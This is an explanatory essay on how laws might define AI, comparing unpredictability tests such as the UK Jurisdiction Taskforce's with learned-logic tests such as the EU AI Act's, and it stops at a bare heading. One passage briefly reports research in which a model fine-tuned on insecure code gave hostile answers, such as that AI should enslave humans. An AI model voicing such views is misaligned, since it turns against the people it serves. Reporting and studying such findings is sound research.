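# Unpredictability and learned logic as legal definitions of AI

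## What a legal definition of AI is for, and how it can fail

Governments around the world are writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and drafters must decide which software these laws cover. The term itself is little help, because people apply it to programs that play games, write text, predict the structure of proteins or diagnose eye disease, and tend to stop applying it once a technique becomes familiar. Drafters need a test that a company, a regulator and a judge can each apply to a particular program, preferably with the same result.

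Two possible legal definitions of AI draw on common intuitions about how it differs from other software. An unpredictability test counts software as AI if nobody can predict its outputs from its inputs. A learned-logic test counts software as AI if the rule linking inputs to outputs was learned from data rather than written by a person. How well either test would work depends first on the purpose of the definition in the statute.

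### A gate in front of the duties

The legal researcher Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides the scope of a regulation into what it regulates, whom, where and from when. A definition of AI usually fixes the "what". The law's duties apply only to software that meets the definition, and they may be heavy even before that software has harmed anybody.

Hiring software in the European Union is a good illustration. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats recruitment as a high-risk use. As Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, sets out, the supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks continuously, test it before launch, keep logs of events and make sure people can oversee it. None of this waits for a rejected applicant to prove unfair treatment. A rival product that does the same job but falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system escapes all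 of it, even if it treats applicants worse. (Discrimination law still binds the employer in both cases.)

In the United States, the wording of legal definitions has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, gives this as a reason for legislators to get the definition right in the statute itself.

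### Too wide and too narrow

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers things that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses things that its purpose gives reason to cover. A school that bans "knives" to prevent violence has an over-inclusive rule, because the ban also applies to the butter knives in its canteen. A café's no-smoking rule that mentions only burning tobacco is under-inclusive, because it doesn't cover e-cigarettes, even though other customers object to the vapour too.

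Both errors have happened with software. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes a task force that New York's city council set up in 2017 to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems". One city agency objected that the working definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. The argument over scope took up much of the task force's eighteen months, and its members eventually narrowed their aim to identifying which systems should be overseen. The opposite danger appeared in Britain in 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams and regulators used an algorithm to produce grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The algorithm used decades-old methods, so a law aimed only at complex modern AI would have missed it. Yet it raised the same concerns about bias, and public anger led senior officials to resign.

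A single definition can fail in both directions. Suppose a law covers machines able to achieve goals in the world. That takes in game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating. It also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, since the car does not achieve its goal. (Schuett takes the example of the car from another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer.)

Critics of broad definitions often point out that they would cover a spreadsheet, but it is not obvious that this is an error. Cavello and colleagues note that a spreadsheet matters a great deal when somebody uses it to make consequential decisions about people. California's privacy regulator took a middle course in rules it finalised in September 2025, which exempt calculators and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making.

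Few definitions fit exactly, so Weitzel advises drafters to decide whether to err on the broad or the narrow side. An over-inclusive definition puts compliance costs on harmless software, which large firms bear more easily than small ones, while an under-inclusive definition leaves loopholes. He would accept an over-inclusive definition for autonomous weapons, where the worst outcome is a developer engineering around the law. For telemarketing he would accept a narrower one, because a few unwanted calls do less damage than imposing compliance costs on every maker of mobile apps.

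### Six criteria, and an argument for dropping the word

Width is only part of what lawyers ask of a definition. Schuett collected the requirements from EU and US law and from ordinary good practice in drafting, and arrived at six:

- A definition must not be over-inclusive. In the EU this follows from the principle of proportionality, which forbids the Union to go further than its objectives require.
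- It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve what its makers wanted.
- It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a given case falls under it. The EU principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine both demand this. In 1926 the US Supreme Court condemned statutes so vague that "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess" at their meaning.
- It must be understandable, if possible to people without expert knowledge.
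- It should be practicable, meaning that people can settle a case with little effort and with information they normally have.
- It should be flexible, which in practice means avoiding elements that new technology will soon make obsolete.

A court can strike down a regulation that breaches the higher-ranking principles behind these criteria. Practicability is especially important for software, because the supplier usually holds the evidence of how a program was developed.

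Schuett then graded existing definitions of AI, including classic academic ones and those written by lawmakers. He failed them on over-inclusion, under-inclusion and precision, called their understandability and practicability debatable, and passed them only on flexibility. He concedes that the grading is subjective. He concludes that laws should leave out the term "AI" and target specific risks. Drafters can describe those risks by how the software is made, what people use it for, or what it can do.

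Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most of the vague legal terms courts already handle, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He adds that the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act relied on the term in name only, because a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses determined what it covered. This is less true of the adopted Act, which replaced the list of techniques with a single general definition.

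His own alternatives do not meet all six criteria either. He grades a description of the technique as precise, understandable and practicable, but on its own both too broad and too narrow. A description of the use avoids over-inclusion but still groups together products with very different risks. He therefore recommends combining elements, and his sample clause covers facial recognition for law enforcement "based on supervised learning", which means fitting a model to labelled examples. This is a learned-logic test, so a drafter who leaves out the word "AI" must still distinguish learned software from hand-written software.

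How much this matters depends on the duties in the law. Cavello and colleagues point out that discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and that a law against them can apply to any tool. They also urge drafters to consider not defining AI at all. Some duties, though, make sense only for software that learned from data. For example, the AI Act sets requirements on the quality of training data, and a program that people wrote rule by rule has no training data to check.

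### What drafters have written so far

Weitzel's 2025 survey, the widest count of existing definitions, covers 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. He sorted the words of each definition by hand into common elements. Thirty-two of the documents contain no definition. Among the other 68, the most common element is autonomy or decision-making (54 documents), followed by being a "system" (48), running on a machine or something similar (48), learning or adapting (46), producing outputs (42), resembling humans (36), pursuing objectives (33), inference (31) and a named technique such as neural networks (17).

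About two thirds of the documents that define AI mention learning, though often as one option among several. Unpredictable output is not among the elements Weitzel counted.

Weitzel's best-known finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI. (The article's abstract uses a sundial as the example instead.) The finding depends on words that the definitions leave undefined, such as "infers". If a machine infers whenever it uses a fixed relation to turn an input into a new statement about the world, then a chart converting cups to litres infers, and so does a mercury thermometer. A judge would probably resist that reading, so the figure is best taken as a measure of what the words permit. The 32 missing definitions are also less alarming than they look, because many are missing from declarations and national strategies, which impose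 no duties and so don't need a definition to settle what they cover. Weitzel did find some binding laws among them, though.

Cavello and colleagues found that American legislative staff often copy an existing definition of AI, whole or with light changes, and have little insight into its assumptions. Cavello and colleagues also trace nearly all current definitions to four families.

The oldest of these definitions is the one of "artificial intelligence" that the US Congress included in a defence authorisation act in 2018. It gives five alternative descriptions, including systems that work "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight" and systems that learn from experience. Here "unpredictable" describes the circumstances, not the output. The definition's breadth suited a department that wanted to coordinate budgets, but it has caused trouble where regulators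 borrowed the text.

A 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of given objectives. The definition in the EU's AI Act is based on this one.

The term "automated decision system" comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that never passed but that many later drafters have copied. It covers any computational process that makes or facilitates decisions affecting consumers. European data protection law has a related concept, the automated decision, which is a decision about a person made by technical means with little or no human involvement. These definitions don't depend on unpredictability or learned logic, so they treat a hand-written program and a neural network the same if both make the same decision.

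"General-purpose AI", from the AI Act, is the newest of the four families. It covers models that others can adapt to many uses, and drafters who use this kind of definition often rely on the amount of computation used in training. Cavello and colleagues warn against treating the four families as rivals, since drafters mix them freely.

### How the software produces an output

Both tests turn on what happens between input and output, and that differs a good deal from one kind of software to another.

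A rules engine applies explicit if-then rules written by people, such as a rule that a household of three with an income below a certain figure receives a certain payment. The program takes the facts of a claim, finds the rules whose conditions match, and carries them out. Anyone with the rules and the facts can work through the same steps on paper. Such a program is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input and internal state always give the same output.

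A trained model is software whose internal numbers come from fitting it to data. For example, a formula for credit risk might be *score = a × income − b × missed payments*. People choose the form of the formula, and a fitting program finds *a* and *b*. The program tries values, compares the resulting scores with what past borrowers did, and adjusts the values until the error stops falling. After that, scoring a new applicant is plain arithmetic. A neural network works the same way, but with many layers of such arithmetic and up to billions of numbers, most of which do not correspond to anything a person could name.

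Developers often freeze a model's parameters before release. Other models keep learning in use and change from what the developer delivered. Weitzel found that most definitions ignore this distinction, which he considers a mistake. A frozen model can be fully deterministic even when nobody could predict its output without running it.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained models that continue a text. Given the words so far, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, because always taking the most likely fragment produces stiff prose. The same question can therefore get different answers.

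In a finished product, a language model is usually surrounded by a scaffold of ordinary program code that feeds it prompts, calls tools such as search engines, and filters its output. In a Google research project that Weitzel describes, one program prompted a language model to write code for a mathematical puzzle, tested the code, sent back an improved prompt, and repeated this until the code beat the best known solution. People wrote the outer program, the model had learned from data, and the model wrote the code that solved the puzzle. None of the documents in Weitzel's survey defines "system", so it is unclear which of these parts a legal test should examine.

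An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If someone asks it to book the cheapest train on Friday, the model reads the request and a list of available tools, then writes out which tool to use. The scaffold runs that tool and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again until it judges the task finished. In the Google project, programmers fixed the order of the steps in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses the order case by case. Cavello and colleagues think that definitions built on the word "decision" may need another look, because a lawyer could dispute whether an agent's action is a decision.

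### Ten systems for trying out a definition

One way to check a definition is to test it on a fixed list of examples. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) did this with a set of AI techniques, other computing and work from outside computing. It graded proposals from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Brazil, and found none appropriate for regulation. This method is weak because someone must first sort the examples into AI and not-AI, which is the point in dispute. The ten systems below are not sorted in advance. Several differ from a neighbour in only one respect, so a definition that treats the two differently must depend on that respect.

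| System | How it produces its output |
|---|---|
| Tax spreadsheet | Applies formulas that a person typed in to figures that a person enters |
| Benefits rules engine | Applies written eligibility rules to the facts of each claim |
| Slot machine | Draws a random number and looks up the payout in a fixed table |
| Credit scorecard built by hand with fitted weights | Adds up points for each answer; analysts chose the questions and bands, and a fit to past loans set the points |
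| Credit scorecard with machine-chosen cut-offs | Adds up points in the same way, but a program also chose the bands by searching past loans |
| Frozen fraud-detection neural network | Gives each payment a risk score, using numbers that training set and that no longer change |
| Chess program with a hand-written evaluation | Searches through very many possible moves and rates the positions by a formula that people wrote |
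| Language model behind fixed templates | Reads a customer's message and selects one of several replies that people wrote in advance |
| Agent that chooses its tools | Receives a goal, then picks and carries out its own sequence of actions |
| Rules engine whose code a language model wrote | Applies explicit if-then rules to each case, with a language model as their author |

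## Writing an unpredictability test

The fullest definition of AI by its unpredictability comes from England. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on who is liable when AI causes unintended harm. The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous".

### What the Taskforce meant by "autonomous"

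The statement describes existing law. English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI, and the Taskforce thought that doubt about liability might put businesses off using it. The 130-page document therefore sets out how a court would probably treat AI in contract, negligence, product liability and cases about false statements by chatbots. It doesn't bind any court. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement also leaves out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities.

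"Autonomous" here means able to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the January 2026 draft, the Taskforce explains the word with three features: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning between the two, and limited user control over the output. For example, a lawyer who has a language model summarise a contract can't tell beforehand which clause it will leave out, find out afterwards why it did so, or reliably prevent the omission with instructions.

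The drafters defined AI by its behaviour rather than by a technology such as machine learning, because the behaviour creates the legal difficulty. Liability normally starts from something a person did or failed to do, and English private law has never had to deal with autonomy in anything but humans. If software does something that nobody set in advance, it is harder to say whose act caused the harm, whether the software is a neural network or something not yet invented. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, describes the definition as deliberately neutral about technology.

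The Taskforce also considered "adaptability", a system's capacity to learn. The UK government's 2023 White Paper on AI had used both ideas, and the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) treats autonomy and adaptiveness as a pair. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the Taskforce dropped adaptability because any legal problem it causes would already arise from autonomy. Dropping it removed the part of the definition closest to a learned-logic test. A credit scorecard with weights fitted to past loans involves some learning, but it is hard to call it autonomous in the Taskforce's sense because anyone can add up its points.

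The consultation asked whether the definition was appropriate, and the final version kept it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists the changes to other parts, which include new passages on duties an organisation can't delegate, harm with several causes and victims who were partly at fault, and a rewritten discussion of defamation.

Critics have mostly objected to the definition's consequences rather than its wording, though A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls it "deceptively simple and all-encompassing". In its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers declined to comment on the definition but warned against one argument that it invites. If a court held that a system's own learning broke the chain of causation between its developer and the harm, injured people would have nobody to claim against. The Taskforce expects courts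 to be slow to accept that argument.

The definition is still not ready for use in a statute. It is unclear whether software needs all three features or whether they are only illustrations. The definition also doesn't specify to whom the output must be unpredictable, or how unpredictable it must be. These gaps matter little in a statement about existing law, because the same negligence rules apply to the maker of a perfectly predictable program. The Taskforce itself thinks that in many cases of harm the AI's autonomy will make no difference to causation. But if a law imposed duties that depended on whether software counts as AI, people would litigate each gap.

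### Unpredictable circumstances

The defence authorisation act that the US Congress passed in 2018 also uses the word "unpredictable", but to describe the circumstances in which a system works. Under section 238(g), AI "includes" five things. The first is any system that performs tasks in such circumstances without much human oversight, or that improves by learning from data. The others are systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities, systems designed to think or act like a human, techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally.

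A thermostat and a slot machine show the difference between unpredictable circumstances and unpredictable outputs. A thermostat works unsupervised in weather that nobody can forecast months ahead, so it fits the words about circumstances fairly well. Yet its output is entirely predictable, because it turns the heating on whenever the temperature falls below the set level. A slot machine does the same task in the same conditions all day, but nobody can foresee its next result. A test for unpredictable outputs therefore covers the slot machine and leaves out the thermostat, while this part of the defence act does the opposite.

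The wording made sense for its original purpose. Mark Dalton, who analyses the section in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, reads its five-part structure as a sign that the Department of Defense chose comprehensiveness over precision. A military buyer also has good reason to care whether a machine will keep working in conditions its designers didn't anticipate. But a drafter who borrows the phrase to capture surprising software will get the wrong set of systems. The verb "includes" adds uncertainty, because it lets a court find that something outside all five descriptions is also AI.

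### What the drafter has to settle

Almost any software is unpredictable to somebody. A person who has never seen the formulas in a tax spreadsheet can't predict what figure it will return, and a benefits claimant often can't predict what result a rules engine will produce in their case. A test based on what users can foresee would cover both programs.

Developers know more, but a test based on their foresight would classify the same program as AI if its developer was careless and never studied it, and as ordinary software if its developer was careful. Developers also have an interest in the answer. A firm would tell a regulator that it can predict its product, to escape the statute, but tell a court hearing a negligence claim that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

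An outside expert who can test the system is a better standard. Patent law already uses a similar one, an imaginary person skilled in the relevant field, to decide whether an invention was obvious. The expert gets the documentation, a working copy of the system and some time with them, and the legal question is what she can foresee after that.

The test's coverage depends largely on what the expert may do with the copy. An expert who may run it on the very input she has to predict will be right about every deterministic program, including a frozen neural network, so the test will cover almost nothing. If she may not calculate at all, she can't predict the tax spreadsheet either. A workable rule would let her experiment freely beforehand but not run the system on the test cases. She could still train a second model to imitate the first, and the drafter has to say whether that counts as foresight.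 The imitation may predict very well without anyone understanding why the system does what it does.

The statute also has to specify which feature of the output a person must predict. A customer-service model that picks one of twelve fixed replies may make an unexpected choice, but the wording of each reply is known in advance. A model that writes its own replies may almost never produce the expected sentence, yet nearly always give the expected kind of answer. A test based on exact wording would therefore cover every chatbot that writes its own replies, while one based on the type of answer might cover few of them.

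In negligence law, foreseeability depends on the kind of event rather than the particular event. The Taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer is liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The maker of a delivery robot can't foresee which pedestrian it will hit, or when, but can foresee that it might hit one. Totals can also be predictable when single results are not. The operator of a slot machine can't foresee the next payout, but knows to a fraction of a per cent what the machine will pay over a year.

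Finally, the drafter must decide how many cases to test, where to draw them from, and what error rate to allow. Suppliers will tend to choose cases that are easy to predict. A clause covering these choices might read: *A system falls within this Act if an independent assessor, after thirty days with the system and its documentation, correctly predicts its decision in fewer than 90 per cent of 200 cases drawn at random from its use, without running the system on those cases.* Each of the numbers is a policy choice, and the worked example below shows a gap in the clause.

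### Unpredictable and non-deterministic

An unpredictable system can be deterministic, though commentators often treat "unpredictable" and "non-deterministic" as the same thing. Robolawyer (2026), a blog by the maker of a rule-based legal tool, explains the Taskforce's "outputs that were not programmed" as non-deterministic outputs, and infers that rule-based automation falls outside the definition. That conclusion may be right, but not because rule-based automation is deterministic. A frozen fraud-detection network always gives the same payment the same score, yet nobody can say what that score will be without computing it. A slot machine is non-deterministic, even though its makers understand it completely.

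Language models complicate this because their answers vary when they shouldn't. Providers offer a setting called temperature that controls how much chance goes into choosing each next fragment of text. At zero, the program always takes the most likely fragment, so the same question should get the same answer every time, but often it doesn't.

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They asked a large open language model to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, repeating the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 fragments of text. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

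The cause lies partly in rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Many engineers had blamed the variation on rounding combined with the way chips do many sums at once and finish them in no fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab found that it came mainly from the way servers group requests. To keep its chips busy, a provider processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group depends on how many people are using the service. Group size affects the order of the additions. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two fragments are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest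 of the text.

When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that group size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds to do work that the usual software did in 26. So a provider can make its model deterministic by giving up some speed. If the law covered only non-deterministic software, that change would take the model outside the law, but the model's answer to a new question would be just as hard to predict.

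Hand-written programs can be just as surprising. One four-line program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1, counting the steps. The count is 10 for 26, 111 for 27 and 18 for 28, and the sequence that starts at 27 climbs above 9,000 along the way. The rule is public, short and deterministic, but a person who understands it perfectly still has to work through the steps to find the count. The chess program with a hand-written evaluation is a larger example, since its programmers wrote every line and would still lose to it.

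### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that a theorem published by the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 proves that an unpredictability test is impossible to apply. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

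No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "reject". If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program X ever finishes. A new program would run X with its printing switched off and then print "reject" if X finished, so the checker's answer for the new program would show whether X ever finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every X.

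A statute that required certainty, for every conceivable program, about whether it could ever produce a forbidden output would therefore be impossible to satisfy, but few regulators need that. The theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about one particular program, which engineers do routinely for railway signals and aircraft controls. It also concerns programs with no limit on their memory or the length of their inputs. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions has only 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a computer can try them all. For a language model that reads 1,000 fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible inputs has 5,001 digits. Testing them all is infeasible because there are too many, not because of Rice's theorem. The theorem also doesn't help to distinguish AI from other software, because it applies equally to programs that people wrote by hand.

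A regulator who samples needs only an estimate with a known margin of error, which the theorem does not rule out. But if 200 random cases contain no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a system that makes a million decisions a year, that means up to about 15,000 harmful ones. A random sample may also miss behaviour that depends on a rare input, such as a particular phrase in a CV.

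### Two hundred job applications

The result of an unpredictability test can depend heavily on the drafter's choices, as in this example with invented numbers. A company uses a language model to screen job applications. For each one, the model writes a short assessment that ends in "accept" or "reject". An independent assessor studies the system for a month and then predicts its output for 200 new applications, of which the model rejects 180. She never predicts the exact wording, but she correctly predicts "accept" or "reject" in 190 cases. In the other ten, she predicted "reject" and the model accepted the applicant.

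| What the assessor has to predict | Correct | Verdict at a 90 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of the assessment | 0 of 200 | Unpredictable, so covered |
| Accept or reject | 190 of 200 | Predictable, so not covered |
| Accept, among the applicants whom the model accepted | 10 of 20 | Unpredictable, so covered |
| Accept or reject, by somebody who writes "reject" every time | 180 of 200 | Predictable, so not covered |

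Whether the law covers the system depends on the row. For a rejected applicant, the result is surely what counts, so a drafter concerned with fairness in hiring would choose the second row over the first. But the last row shows a flaw in the sample clause. An assessor who knows nothing about the system and writes "reject" on every line scores exactly 90 per cent, which takes the system outside the Act. Where one result is much more common than the other, a raw percentage mostly measures how lopsided the results are. A better clause would compare the assessor's score with the score from always guessing the most common result, or would require her to reach the threshold separately for acceptances and rejections.

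Her result also depends on which applications she happened to sample. She got 190 out of 200 right, or 95 per cent, but another 200 applications would give a somewhat different figure. The standard calculation puts her true success rate between about 91 and 97 per cent. If the threshold is 90 per cent, her result is reasonably safe. If it is 95 per cent, a new sample could easily reverse the outcome, because even with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent, a sample of 200 would fall short about four times in ten. She would need about 1,800 cases to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point either way.

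Some doubt about the true rate always remains, so the law has to specify who has the burden of proof, which can decide close cases. If the company must prove that the rate is at least 90 per cent, 190 correct predictions are enough, but 185 are not, because the plausible range would extend down to 88 per cent. If the regulator must prove that the rate is below 90 per cent, 185 correct predictions leave the company outside the law. A supplier allowed to repeat the assessment will eventually pass with a lucky sample unless the law counts every attempt.

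### How well people and tools predict models

Experiments give some idea of how well an assessor could predict a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, all of them programming tasks. When they then asked the model a set of selected questions on other subjects, it gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the first paper's publication found this result highly unexpected. The experts failed to foresee a broad kind of behaviour, which is a much more serious failure of prediction than missing the exact words.

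Forecasts of how often something happens have been more successful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) examines whether a small test can reveal risks that appear only when millions of people use a model. For each test question, the researchers estimated the probability of a dangerous answer, such as help with making a hazardous chemical. They then used the highest probabilities to work out how the maximum grows with the number of questions. This let them forecast the emergence of bad behaviour at up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Such a forecast doesn't identify the next user to receive a dangerous answer, but a developer can use it to judge whether to expect any, which is mostly what a regulator concerned with safety would want to know.

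An assessor may not need to see inside the model. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked models follow-up questions about their own answers and recorded how probable different replies were. A simple formula fitted to these probabilities could predict whether the original answer was correct, often better than methods that read the model's internal numbers. This matters in law because suppliers tend to resist disclosing a model's internals.

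Models have some advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict features of its own answers to new prompts, and trained a different model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, though only on simple tasks. If the supplier's own model is the best available predictor, a test that allows its use will exclude more software from the definition of AI than a test that relies on an outside expert with pen and paper.

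The results depend so heavily on the feature and the tools that "unpredictability" hardly describes a fixed property of a system unless both are specified. A score also applies to only one version of a model. The insecure-code experiment shows that extra training on a narrow subject can greatly change behaviour elsewhere, so a supplier who retrains a model would need a new assessment. Agents would probably need longer tests as well, because their actions are often harder to foresee than a single answer.

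### When somebody learns to predict the system

Under an unpredictability test, a system stops being covered by the law once people understand it well enough to predict its behavior. Whether this is desirable depends on the law's purpose.

A law against unforeseen accidents might require constant monitoring, an emergency stop and compulsory insurance. These duties make sense when a firm doesn't know what its product will do. If the firm studies the product until it can reliably predict its behavior, the reason for the duties is gone, and lifting them rewards research that everybody should want. The firm can still be liable under ordinary negligence law, and the case against it is stronger because it should have prevented harm it could foresee.

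However, the same knowledge that frees a firm from the statute also exposes it to claims for damages, so whether the firm wants to know depends on which costs more. The Taskforce's statement raises a similar worry by suggesting that a developer who sends out updates to deal with known risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman remarks that this might seem to reward doing nothing, but answers that doing nothing carries a larger risk, both of causing harm and of falling below the standard of care. The same answer probably holds for prediction where the harm is serious, such as an injury that would lead to a claim. It is much weaker where the harm is small for each of many people who will never sue.

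An unpredictability test works badly in a law against unfair treatment. Suppose a hiring model marks down everyone with a gap in their employment history. An assessor who notices this can predict its rejections almost perfectly, so the law stops covering the system just when someone has found out what is wrong with it. The British exam grades of 2020 raise the same problem. They came from a statistical formula, so anyone with the formula and the data could have calculated a pupil's grade in advance, but this would not have helped the pupil. Consistent discrimination is easier to predict than erratic discrimination, and it does more damage. The person who can predict a decision is also usually not the person it affects, and an expert's ability to predict a rejection does nothing for an applicant who doesn't know the rule and can't contest it.

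An unpredictability test would also make products' legal status unstable, whatever the law's purpose. A better prediction tool could suddenly take a whole class of products out of regulation, and the next update might bring some of them back. Suppliers couldn't plan for that, and regulators couldn't keep a register. A drafter could fix the status of each version at launch, or use predictability to adjust the duties for software that another test already covers. For instance, an Act might require every supplier of hiring software to measure how well an outsider can predict its decisions, and require closer human supervision where the score is low. A system with a high score would still have to treat applicants fairly.

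## Writing a learned-logic test

A learned-logic test depends on where the software's rule came from, which doesn't change when people get better at predicting the output. The most influential example is the definition in the EU's AI Act, although it is not a pure learned-logic test.

### The verb in Article 3

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists seven elements in that definition. A tax spreadsheet has nearly all of them, though hardly anybody would call it AI.

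| Words of Article 3(1) | Does a tax spreadsheet fit? |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Yes, it runs on a computer |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Probably. A person types in the figures, but the program produces the result by itself |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It doesn't matter, because "may" makes learning during use optional |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes, it works out the tax due |
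| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | No |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Arguably, since "such as" leaves the list open |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes, somebody pays the bill |

"Infers" is the only word in the Act's definition that clearly excludes a spreadsheet. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made this point about the final text, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) starts from it. "Autonomy" does little to narrow the definition, because in the Act it means some independence from human involvement, which is close to plain automation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave the word a much narrower meaning.

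The Act covers a system that infers *how to* generate outputs, and the European Commission takes those words to refer to the phase in which people build the system. Engineers usually use "inference" to mean applying a finished model to a new case, and in that sense Weitzel's cups-to-litres chart comes close to inferring. But a person worked out the chart's conversion, whereas a fitted credit model gets its method from records of past borrowers. A frozen fraud-detection network also qualifies, because the Commission looks at the whole life of a system and does not require every element of the definition to be present in every phase.

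### What Recital 12 excludes and includes

EU laws open with recitals, numbered statements of reasons. They don't bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies). It describes inference as including the ability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and as going beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

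That would be a learned-logic test if the recital went no further. However, it names two families of AI techniques, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". In the second, people write down what they know and a program draws conclusions from it. The European Commission gives the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which reason from a patient's symptoms using rules that doctors supplied. People wrote every rule in such a system, so one sentence of the recital seems to exclude it and another includes it.

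The Commission doesn't resolve the conflict. Its guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from expert systems that are AI. It might be distinguishing programs that combine rules into conclusions nobody listed from programs that carry out fixed steps. But a benefits rules engine also combines rules, for instance about household size, income and residence. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers for Data Protection Report, argues that the guidelines magnify the recital's contradictions.

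The Act's duties confirm that lawmakers expected some AI to involve no learning. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data behind high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded it to apply those standards to training, validation and testing data if developers trained a model, and only to testing data if they didn't. So the Act defines AI fairly widely and uses a pure learned-logic test for the one duty that needs it. Drafters elsewhere could copy that arrangement.

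### From a list of techniques to one verb

Poretschkin and Naeven summarise how the wording came about. The Commission's 2021 draft attached a list of methods that counted as AI. Besides machine learning, it named general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. Critics objected that this would cover a lot of conventional software. Some also feared that a list would miss future techniques, or that lawmakers couldn't update it fast enough.

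In a 2022 compromise draft, the Council, which represents the national governments, deleted the list. It instead described machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in two recitals, which classed logistic regression, a common statistical method, as machine learning. The final 2024 text omits the list and does not mention logistic regression. By Schuett's criteria, the lawmakers gave up precision to gain flexibility.

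The Act's first revision, the Digital Omnibus adopted on 8 July 2026, left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged. It rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized firms. It also postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The guidelines on the definition also seem to remain in place. The European Commission published them as a draft on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025, keeping the passages that critics had attacked. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still referred readers to the July version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The first two cases to reach the Court under the Act concern a different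 article, according to Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026).

### Paragraph 42

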